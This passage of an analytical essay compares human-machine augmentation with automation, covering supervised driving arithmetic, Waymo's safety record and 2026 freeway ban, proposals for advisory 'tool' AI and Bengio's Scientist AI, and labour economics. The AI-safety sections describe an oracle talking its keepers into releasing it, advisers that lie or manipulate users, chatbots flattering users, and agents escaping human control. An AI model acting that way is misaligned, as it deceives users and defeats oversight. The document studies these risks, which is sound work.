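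This is a company's own account of why it chose the product it was developing, and it leaves out how many employees stopped paying attention, for how long, and whether there were any crashes. Still, the employees had unusually strong reasons to be careful, since they had signed a promise and were on camera, and ordinary owners would probably do no better. Two of the yardsticks also conflicted in this test, because the car gave its drivers excellent support by letting them relax, which made them less fit to correct it.

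### How supervision can make a car less safe

Some simple arithmetic shows when a half-way design is worse than no automation. Let *h* be the share of dangerous situations that a driver mishandles without help. Let *m* be the share that the automatic system mishandles, and *u* the share of the system's mistakes that the supervising driver fails to correct. The supervised car then mishandles *m* × *u* of the situations, and is safer than the unaided driver only if

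*m* × *u* < *h*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unaided driver mishandles 1 dangerous situation in 10,000 and a driver-assistance system mishandles 1 in 1,000. If a driver supervising the system misses 1 in 100 of its mistakes, the combined failure rate is 1 in 100,000, ten times better than the unaided driver's. If the driver's attention drifts and half of the mistakes get through, the rate is 1 in 2,000, five times worse than the unaided driver's.

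Now suppose an update halves the system's mistakes. The driver notices how well it works, relaxes further and misses 80 per cent of the mistakes that remain. The supervised car now mishandles 1 situation in 2,500, which is only slightly safer than before the update and still four times as dangerous as the driver alone. A system that mishandled 1 situation in 50,000 would be safer than any of these except the car with an ideal supervisor, whether or not anyone was watching.

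In this sense, the middle can be worse than both ends. But this doesn't justify letting today's partly automated cars drive without supervision. In the first example, even the inattentive driver catches half of the system's mistakes, so the car would be twice as dangerous with nobody watching. In terms of the three baselines, the pair does better than the machine alone but worse than the person alone.

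Arithmetic cannot show whether real cars are in this position. IIHS gives two reasons to expect a high *u*: supervising is monotonous, which wears down attention, and many drivers trust the systems too much. But *h* varies too. Someone at the end of a six-hour drive is tired with or without automation, and might be less tired with it. Crash records are difficult to interpret. People use partial automation mostly on freeways and in easy conditions, so a low crash rate per mile may only reflect easier driving. Cars that have it usually have emergency braking too, which could account for some of the crashes avoided. A convincing test would compare cars of the same model, all with emergency braking, on the same roads with and without partial automation.

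Emergency braking reverses the roles, and the multiplication then works in the driver's favour. The person makes the mistakes and the machine fails to correct some share of them, but boredom does not increase that share. Drivers also stay in practice because they still do all the driving. Bainbridge discussed a similar arrangement, in which computers counteract human error. Unless a task has to follow a fixed sequence, she preferred checks on the effects of people's actions, which leave them free to work in their own way. Emergency braking is a check of this kind, since it responds when a car is too close to a lorry, however the driver got there.

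The design still has drawbacks. It may brake when there is no hazard, which could get the car hit from behind, and a driver who relies on it may follow other cars more closely. It also doesn't make a commute less tiring.

Emergency braking is a good way to make human driving safer, but its benefit is limited mainly by the kinds of crash it can prevent. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, collected police records of about 900,000 crash involvements of human drivers around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, excluding those on freeways. Rear-end crashes made up 31 per cent. If emergency braking prevented all of these, more than two thirds of the total would remain, including most collisions at junctions. Versions that recognise pedestrians and cyclists could prevent somewhat more, but those crashes added only about 3 per cent.

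### Having the car watch the driver

Carmakers monitor drivers to try to keep them attentive during partial automation. Sensors check for hands on the steering wheel, or a camera follows the driver's head and eyes, and the car gives a warning if the driver seems to have stopped watching. Bainbridge mentions a similar proposal from 1981, before these cars existed, to have a computer track operators' eye movements and check that they were looking at their instruments properly.

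A camera would certainly have caught the man looking for his laptop, which is useful because the most blatant inattention is probably also the most dangerous. But a camera measures only where people look, so it would have missed the inattention of the operators who copied out readings without noticing them. Watching the road also does not keep drivers in practice at steering.

Effective driver monitoring also takes away some of what people like about partial automation. A driver who must stay as alert as before may find the trip just as tiring, and duller. Carmakers therefore have a commercial reason to make the monitoring lenient.

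Researchers would have to measure *u* directly to find out how well a monitoring system works. They could put drivers in a simulator, let the automation fail without warning after an hour, and count how many took over correctly with and without monitoring. Time spent looking at the road is easier to record but is only a proxy for *u*. Bainbridge warned against making a real system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

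Monitoring the driver is most useful if the car can act safely when the driver does not respond, for example by pulling over and stopping, because safety then no longer depends entirely on getting the driver to respond. But a car that can always get itself to a safe place already has one of the hardest abilities a driverless car needs, so the driver is less necessary.

### Waymo's record on city streets

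Waymo compares its cars' crashes with those of human drivers and publishes the results. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271.3 million miles with no human driver and had been in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS or collaborate with it, independently reached almost the same figure using a smaller set of earlier miles.

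| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Areas | Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta | the same without Atlanta |
| Roads in the human comparison | no freeways | no freeways |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
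| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The rates differ so much because the two analyses deal with unreported crashes in opposite ways. Until a rule change in June 2025, Waymo had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people never tell the police about roughly a third of injury crashes. Waymo counted all of its own injury crashes and raised the human figure to allow for the unreported ones. Without that adjustment, its 82 per cent would be about 74. The IIHS researchers left the human figure unchanged and instead read the description of every crash involving a driverless or test vehicle. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of them. That judgement is subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the cars.

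The IIHS study found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report, with or without injury, was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Waymo was in 64 such crashes, enough to be confident that the true reduction is between about 60 and 75 per cent. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle only twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, which was also a somewhat lower rate than for human-driven cars.

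The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo's own analysis puts the rate for human drivers there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of that gap. Most of the rest is probably due to location. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Weighting is sensible if those streets are more dangerous. With it, Waymo's analysis gives a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes, whereas the IIHS figures give about 76 per cent.

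About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty, so they had nobody inside to injure. This lowers the number of injury crashes without showing better driving, though fewer injuries are still a benefit. The study recorded no deaths, but that is weak evidence of safety so far, because human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles.

Both analyses compare Waymo (M) with the average of all drivers (P), including those who are drunk, sleepy or texting. Neither compares a driverless car with an alert driver who has emergency braking, which is the best alternative augmentation offers. That combination would do better than the average driver, so Waymo's lead over it must be smaller, but these figures don't show how much smaller.

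The results also apply only to Waymo. Other companies do not publish enough about their mileage to calculate a rate, and two of them ended their programmes after serious accidents. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a driverless car from Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

### Freeways in November 2026

Waymo's record on city streets is strong evidence that a driverless car can be safer there than the average human driver. That record does not cover freeways. Waymo did not begin carrying passengers on California freeways until November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

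Waymo's robotaxis soon had trouble with freeway construction zones. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in one that drove through a construction zone with police behind it. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes him saying that there were signs and lights and that the car sped up. Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and resumed the rides in July.

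The changes did not solve the problem. Waymo's filings list eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*. In one case, three robotaxis drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another robotaxi tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder.

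On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in all five areas where it had been available: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The state will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can recognise and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

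Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and for now the only remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other follows a collision in May at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when the officer told it to but moved again after something blocked its view of the officer, whereas a human driver would remember the instruction. Waymo had finished sending out a software fix by 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

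None of this contradicts the 82 per cent figure. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they would not have counted as injury crashes on any road. But injury counts are slow to reveal this kind of danger, since a car can enter many closures before it meets a worker on foot. Nobody has published how many freeway miles Waymo's cars drove over the period of the eleven incidents, or how often human drivers enter closed lanes, so we can't tell whether Waymo was worse than people at this. The regulator could still see, without that comparison, that an earlier correction had failed.

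The incidents also show how a fleet of driverless cars fails differently from human drivers. Every car running the same software is likely to misread the same closure, as the three near Burlingame did. A correction can also reach every car at once, but it may not work. In late 2025 Waymo sent out an update meant to make its cars wait behind school buses stopped to let children on or off. The cars committed most of their known violations after the update, according to The Straits Times, and the US road safety agency is investigating whether it worked.

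Giving passengers a simple way to make the car pull over could be more useful than expecting them to be ready to take over. Slade had seen the signs that his car ignored, but Google's employees did badly in 2012 when their job was to be ready to take over. Making the car pull over takes no practice and no detailed grasp of the traffic. Waymo reacted much as Bainbridge recommended for processes that can be shut down with little loss. It took the cars off the roads they could not handle and left them running on the streets where they have a good record.

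However, Waymo is again putting specialists behind the wheel for its freeway tests. They have the same task as the volunteers in the Lexus cars, but they do it as a job rather than on their commute home. If the software improves, they too will see fewer mistakes and find it harder to stay ready for the next one.

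## Proposals to build advisers instead of autonomous agents

A hospital or a taxi company can choose between augmentation and automation by asking which does the job better. Some people would keep a person involved even if the machine did better alone. Some AI safety researchers fear that a very capable machine acting alone could escape human control, so they propose machines that only give advice. Some economists fear that workers a machine can replace will lose the power to bargain over their pay.

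### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that studied the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. Its researchers expected such a machine to maximise some goal and wanted to work out how to give it one compatible with what humans want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe from switching on such a machine above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

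He proposed building "tools" instead of "agents". Both kinds of program first use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action. A tool displays it, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well, and the user decides what to do. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Another of his examples was Rybka, the chess engine that many freestyle teams used.

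Karnofsky distinguished tools from "oracles", superintelligent machines that have goals but can only answer questions. Researchers had already discussed oracles and worried that one might persuade its keepers to let it out. A tool such as Google Maps has no goal that misleading a driver would serve, though it may make ordinary mistakes, such as misinterpreting a request or scoring a route badly. If a tool needed more data, it would recommend collecting them and explain why. People could let it collect data without their review once experience had shown that this was safe.

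### Choosing what to tell the user

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that tool AI was not obviously the right approach, though not necessarily a bad one, and that its designers would have to solve most of the same problems. He focused on the step of showing the result to the user, which Karnofsky had treated as simple.

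If someone asks Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A program that gives advice on something this complicated must select a few facts to present, and it needs a standard for doing so. The program may tell useful lies if the standard is whether the user ends up better off, or persuade the user to take drugs if the standard is whether they are happy.

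Accuracy alone doesn't make an adviser safe. Yudkowsky quotes a commenter who imagined a patient asking a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon. This prediction leads the patient to commit suicide, so it proves correct, and the disease is gone at no cost.

Chatbots have since developed a milder form of this problem. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, which reward an answer for its effect on the reader. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that language models flatter users and can reinforce the dangerous beliefs of vulnerable people. Google Maps avoids this problem because it ranks routes by things like distance and traffic, which do not depend on how the driver reacts. So some programs can keep advice separate from action, but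 this takes more than removing the code that carries out the plan.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could judge the advice. Suppose a program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Nobody could tell by reasoning alone whether the protein would fold as promised. But a laboratory could make and test the protein, and testing is often the best answer to Yudkowsky's objection. It works when a trial is cheap and a failure does little damage, but a government cannot test a plan for preventing a war in the same way.

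The medical evidence supports his doubt. Radiologists misused a single number about an X-ray they had just read, and Kenyan clinicians did not act on many sound warnings. A person approving a plan from a much more capable machine would find it harder to tell which parts to accept. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not managed to say precisely how much safety human approval adds.

### Why agents might outcompete tools

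Karnofsky expected most advanced AI to be a tool because most software was. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky was considering only the software that people notice. Computers move data around in memory, cars correct skids, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, all without a person's approval. He saw programs that take human advice, such as some chess programs, as exceptions that occurred mainly where humans could still do something machines could not.

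Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, developed this into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The argument is partly economic. Having a person approve each step takes time and adds labor costs, so a company that lets its program act will outcompete one that doesn't, if the program is good enough. A tool that recommends good actions is also easy to turn into an agent by connecting it to a system that carries them out.

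Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A learning system can decide which examples to study next, which part of an image to examine closely, how long to think about a problem, when to look something up, and which experiment would settle a question. A program that learns to make these choices well will learn more from the same data and computing power. For instance, a classifier that can request labels for the scans it is least certain about should need fewer labelled scans than one that takes them in random order.

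This is a strong argument that good tools will have parts that resemble agents, but a weaker one that they must act on the world. Chess engines choose which lines to search more deeply, and even an engine that does this very well can leave the move to a person. Karnofsky's proposal has trouble with choices that reach outside the computer, such as running an experiment or searching a company's files. A person can approve the important ones, though this slows the work.

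Karnofsky himself became less confident in this approach. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. He had also assumed that people would usually be able to see how a program reached its conclusions, but deep learning made this hard. He still thought tools had potential but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

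The later development of language models fits neither side well. The models gained a wide range of abilities by learning to predict text, which requires no action. Developers then trained them to follow instructions and pursue goals. Customers wanted agents, and in programming many users moved from assistants to agents.

### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed limiting an AI system's task instead of forbidding it to act. He objected that most studies of superintelligence modelled it as a single mind pursuing a goal. He expected developers to produce a growing collection of services, each performing one kind of task and then stopping. One service might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might help develop new services. Together they could eventually do anything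 a superintelligent agent could do, though none would have a long-term plan.

Utah's prescription service is bounded in this sense because it can only renew listed drugs or refer the patient to a doctor. The damage from a mistake is limited to the cases it handles. The service automates work rather than augmenting people, so Drexler's proposal protects people only through the limits on each service. The proposal doesn't keep their skills in use or make them necessary to the work.

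The limits are also easiest to keep for tasks that were already narrow. Someone who wants a business run must either break the job into services and coordinate them, or buy an agent to do the coordinating. Branwen's economic argument applies to the coordinator. Drexler did not deny that people could build such agents, but he thought they would be one product among many and that progress in AI would not depend on them.

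### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most fully developed successor to tool AI is Scientist AI, proposed by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three ingredients of dangerous agency: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals. They want Scientist AI to have a great deal of intelligence, very little ability to affect the world, and no goals. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability that a given answer is true.

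An ordinary language model learns to continue text written by people who had goals, including staying alive and getting their way. The 2026 paper therefore proposes labeling the training data. If someone has written that the Earth is flat, the data would record as fact only that the person wrote it. The machine would have to estimate the probability of the claim itself, which would be treated as a separate, unobserved statement. Its best explanation for the writing may be that the person is mistaken. The machine would likewise learn to explain what liars and schemers write instead of imitating it.

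Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers never reward the predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happened after somebody used its answers. The predictor could still predict the effects of an answer, but nothing in its training would favour answers because of their effects. This addresses Yudkowsky's worry about advice chosen to produce a particular reaction in the user.

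The paper's main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that score about equally well in training, before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one such predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000.

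Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and his colleagues argue that *R* must be tiny because causing a major disaster would take many coordinated wrong answers that all underestimate harm in a consistent way, and that *C* is small because training contains no signal that points towards such a pattern. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem's guarantee depends on them. The paper also sets out requirements for labelling the data but gives no finished method for doing so. The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

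Some predictions cannot be neutral even if the predictor is honest. Suppose a widely trusted machine forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it predicts failure, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it predicts survival, they leave their money in and the bank survives. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one, and choosing between them also decides what happens to the bank. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and would leave the choice to code outside the predictor, following explicit rules that people can inspect. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which outcomes the adviser should bring about.

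### From adviser to guardrail to agent

Bengio's proposal has also moved closer to the agents it was meant to replace. From the start, one of its uses was as a guardrail to check other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how to combine such checks, gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and other code blocks the patch if the risk is above a set limit. People set the limit but take no part in the individual decision. Since the adviser is now advising a program, this arrangement could make automation safer without augmenting anybody.

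In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what would achieve some goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. By April 2026 Bengio was planning to build an agent in much the same way. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents. His agent would ask the Scientist AI predictor how likely each action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes that modified training can give the agent guarantees like the predictor's, but the published theorem covers only the predictor.

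Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to adapt existing models, which would be quicker but would lose the mathematical guarantees. LawZero has raised about $35 million, but a model competitive with the best would cost billions. According to 80,000 Hours, critics think the approach may be less sound in practice than in theory and may arrive too late to matter.

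Another criticism is that a machine that never acts will be a poor scientist. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that data alone can show that two things occur together but not that one causes the other. It adds that somebody has to intervene to establish a cause, so a laboratory whose AI can run its own experiments will get ahead. This is right about observation but does not rule out an adviser. Scientists have already published the results of a vast number of experiments, and a machine can learn about causes from a report of a randomised trial without running the trial itself. Bengio also wants the predictor to help design new experiments for people to carry out. That would be slower than letting the machine run them, so the criticism becomes another version of Branwen's argument about speed.

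The same critic points out that if someone asks Scientist AI how to cure cancer, it might recommend building an agent that can do it. The advice could be correct. A guardrail might block it, but an adviser by itself cannot stop people from building agents.

Much of this argument therefore depends on competition. Karnofsky addressed it briefly in 2012, writing that a programmer greedy enough for power to release an unsafe agent would not use anyone's theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures to prevent the release. That was a fair reply to the Singularity Institute, but it gives no reason to expect that people will choose tools. Bengio thinks the leading AI companies are too busy keeping up with each other to devote staff and attention to a different method. His remedy is international agreement, ideally beginning with a coalition of democracies.

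In some fields, regulators can still decide whether AI may act alone. Germany or Spain can decide whether a radiologist must read every mammogram, and California took Waymo's cars off its freeways within days of the latest incidents. These services and the companies that provide them operate within the regulator's territory, so they are easier to control than software that a competitor can run in another country.

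Even a successful Scientist AI would not remove the danger that Vinge saw in amplifying individuals. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably more likely than people losing control of AI by accident.

### The Turing Trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson worries about a more ordinary concentration of power. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that AI researchers have focused too much on imitating people, a goal he traces to Alan Turing's proposal to test a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. A machine that imitates a worker can replace that worker. The employer then has less need to pay well, and more of the income goes to whoever owns the machine. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because people whose work nobody needs may also lose political influence, and with it the means to change their situation.

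If the machine instead helps workers do things they could not do before, the employer still needs them, and they can insist on a share of what they produce. Brynjolfsson also thinks augmentation creates more wealth in the long run. If inventors in ancient Greece had automated every task of their time, people would have had plenty of pottery and clothing without effort, but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

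He gives three reasons to expect too much automation. Researchers like human performance as a target because it is easy to recognise. Managers find it simpler to put a machine into an existing job than to invent a new way of working. And the United States taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital, which makes machines look cheaper to employers than they are to society.

His argument about bargaining depends on how good the machine is alone. Suppose a worker and a machine together produce $500 of value a day, and the machine would produce $100 without the worker. The employer loses $400 a day if the worker leaves, so the worker can ask for up to that much. If an update lets the machine produce $480 alone, the worker can ask for no more than $20, even though the pair works as before and still produces $500. In terms of the three baselines, the upper limit on the worker's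 pay is B − M, the difference between what the pair produces and what the machine produces alone.

Augmentation therefore protects workers only as long as they add a lot to what the machine can do. A company may keep people involved out of habit or because a regulator requires it. This may preserve their jobs, but in the second case their bargaining power comes from the law. Workers also have less bargaining power if many other people could do the same job with the machine's help, so a tool that makes beginners nearly as good as experts weakens the experts' position even though it augments the beginners.

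### When automating one task augments other workers

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb develop this last point in *The Turing Transformation* (2023), a reply to Brynjolfsson. They argue that automating one task, even by deliberately copying how people do it, can raise the value of other people's skills. They therefore want researchers and governments to focus more on how a technology affects wages and jobs than on whether its designers meant it to automate or augment.

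Google Maps, which Karnofsky held up as a model of a tool that leaves people in charge, helped new drivers in London but threatened the established taxi drivers. To get a licence for a black cab, drivers have to memorise the city's streets, which usually takes years. Navigation programs automated that skill, so a large number of people with no special knowledge of London could earn money by driving, and the cab drivers faced many more competitors.

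The reply shows that nobody can tell from a program's design alone whether it will help workers as a group, but not that the gains will outweigh the losses. That depends on how many people gain and what else they can do. The reply also holds only if some valuable task is left for people. Navigation programs left them the driving, but Waymo's cars now do that too. If an agent can do every part of a job, automating the last part helps customers and owners but leaves no task in that job for another worker.

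Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, three economists at MIT, are closer to Brynjolfsson. They do not think competition makes automation inevitable, and in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023) they propose policies to encourage the alternative:

- Tax employers equally for hiring people and for buying equipment or software.
- Pay for research into technology that complements workers, since companies may neglect it.
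- Strengthen the rules on surveillance at work.
- Set up a centre of AI expertise in government, which could also advise public schools and health services on which products really help their staff.

Equal taxes would remove a reason to automate work that a person does as cheaply as a machine, but they would not save a job that a machine does at a tenth of the cost. Public purchasing could achieve more, because schools and hospitals employ millions of people and their managers need not copy the fastest competitor. Someone would still have to judge which products complement workers. Agrawal and his co-authors give good reasons to think this is hard to predict, so the centre would do better to test products and measure their effects on staff than to rely on the makers' descriptions.

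### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of the largest AI companies publicly debated these questions in November 2026. Early in the month, Sam Altman of OpenAI said it is "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if they must "lose all agency and control and voice in the future" in exchange. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI". The Straits Times reported both remarks in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

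On 25 November Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic held the view the two men were attacking, though neither man had named the company. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the story, *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, some employees think humans will and should hand over authority to superintelligent AI safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed this and said it trains its model, Claude, to preserve human control.

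Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He accused Axios of confusing government by AI with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole program. He said that giving AI more freedom in such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He also said that some rival executives repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without "actually doing anything different in their products".

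That accusation against OpenAI is largely fair, since the company sells a coding agent and reports with some pride how much work its agents do alone. But Amodei's position is less settled than his reply suggests. In February, according to The Straits Times, he had told the *New York Times* that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders who give orders to humans. These remarks give the critics' worry some basis, although the first could be about tasks like driving and the second was a prediction, not a recommendation.

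Anthropic's practice is also in tension with some of its caution. Amodei wrote that he does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, and that limits may be necessary. According to Anthropic's share prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. People still direct that work, so the two statements are compatible, but Amodei did not say where the limit should be.

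All three rejected handing control of society to AI, but none proposed building only advisers. None supported applying Karnofsky's idea to the design of ordinary products.

Amodei gave a reason for keeping people in charge that does not depend on how well AI performs. Supporters of autocracy have always claimed that it decides faster and better than democracy. He doubts this, but wrote that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for better and faster decisions, and that the same applies to government by AI (NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints the text). On this view, a parliament should keep making the laws even if M is greater than B.

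Governing is hard to separate from performing tasks. Deciding one claim for disability benefit is a task, and a machine might do it more accurately than a tired official. But if a machine decides every claim, it also determines in practice what the law on disability means, although no parliament voted to give it that power. Having an official sign each decision would not be enough to prevent this, just as the clinician's name on Nolla's acne prescriptions does not mean that a clinician chose the cream.

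## When a person and a machine together beat the machine alone

Few studies of doctors, programmers or drivers have measured how the person alone, the machine alone and the two together perform on the same cases. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected experiments that did. A search of papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126, of which 74 qualified, providing 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

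The experiments measured different things, such as the percentage of images classified correctly or the error in a predicted house price. To pool them, Vaccaro and her colleagues converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of the usual spread between scores:

*g* = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

with a small correction for experiments that had few participants. If people working alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of 0.64 means that people with the AI average 66.4.

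On average, people working with AI did a good deal better than people working alone, with a pooled effect of *g* = 0.64. But the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, with *g* = −0.23 and a margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07.

The results varied widely between experiments, and the best predictor was which partner was stronger. When the person was better than the AI, the pair outperformed either one alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

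Much of this split is arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that people use AI well only when they are good at the task. Synergy is measured against whichever partner does better alone. When that is the person, the 0.46 is how much the AI helped. When the AI was the stronger partner, it helped people even more, by 0.74, but the pair still did worse than the AI alone because the AI's lead over the person was larger than that gain.

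The type of task also mattered. The pair did worse than the better partner working alone when participants chose from a fixed set of options, as in most diagnosis (*g* = −0.27), but better when they created something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was clear, but the gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally, with a person supplying the idea and a machine filling in the routine parts.

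In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, so the results are mostly about advising people, which is only one way to combine a person and a machine. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the machine in advance. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to support a conclusion.

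The comparison with the better partner is also slightly unfair to the pair. If two partners are about equally good, which one scores higher in a given experiment depends on chance, and the pair has to beat the luckier one. This could explain a little of the shortfall, but hardly a gap as large as −0.54.

### Hotel reviews and birds

To illustrate the split, Vaccaro and colleagues use two tasks from the same study.

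| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who outperform the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. The original study suggests a different explanation.

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) reports an experiment in which 225 online workers each classified 30 items. A third worked alone and a third saw an AI's answers. The rest saw the answers and, on ten of the items, a warning that stated how often the AI was wrong about items of that type. The "AI" was a mock-up that always got 22 of the 30 items right, although the researchers told participants it was 90 per cent accurate.

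Only the participants who saw the warnings did significantly better than people working alone, and the 69 and 90 per cent in the table match their results. In the bird task, the mock AI kept confusing two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw its answers without a warning did worse on the woodpeckers than people who had no AI. So even people who were good at the task needed the warning to know when to distrust the AI and use their own knowledge.

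The hotel reviews show a different failure. The AI was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary reviews, two of the five very short ones, and one of the five with more than three exclamation marks. Since every review was either real or fake, anyone who knew that the AI was usually wrong about a type of review could give the opposite answer. Accepting the AI's answers on the ordinary reviews and reversing them on the other ten would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87 per cent, without any skill at spotting fakes. The warnings gave participants the information they needed to do this, but did not significantly improve their answers on those ten reviews. The warnings helped because participants relied more on the AI for the other 20.

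Cabrera and colleagues also ran a third task, classifying satellite images, which Vaccaro and colleagues do not use as an example. People alone got about 90 per cent right and the AI alone 73 per cent, but the AI did not significantly improve people's accuracy, with or without warnings. People who are more accurate than the AI can achieve synergy with it, but they do not always do so.

### The same result with generative AI

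Most of the AI systems in the 2024 analysis were classifiers, so its results might not have applied to language models. The same three researchers have since built a system that keeps searching for new experiments and adding them to the average. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results up to 26 October 2026 for generative AI only, from studies that were almost all absent from the 2024 analysis.

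| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | mostly classifiers | generative AI only |
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Comparisons that tested synergy | 370 | 171 |

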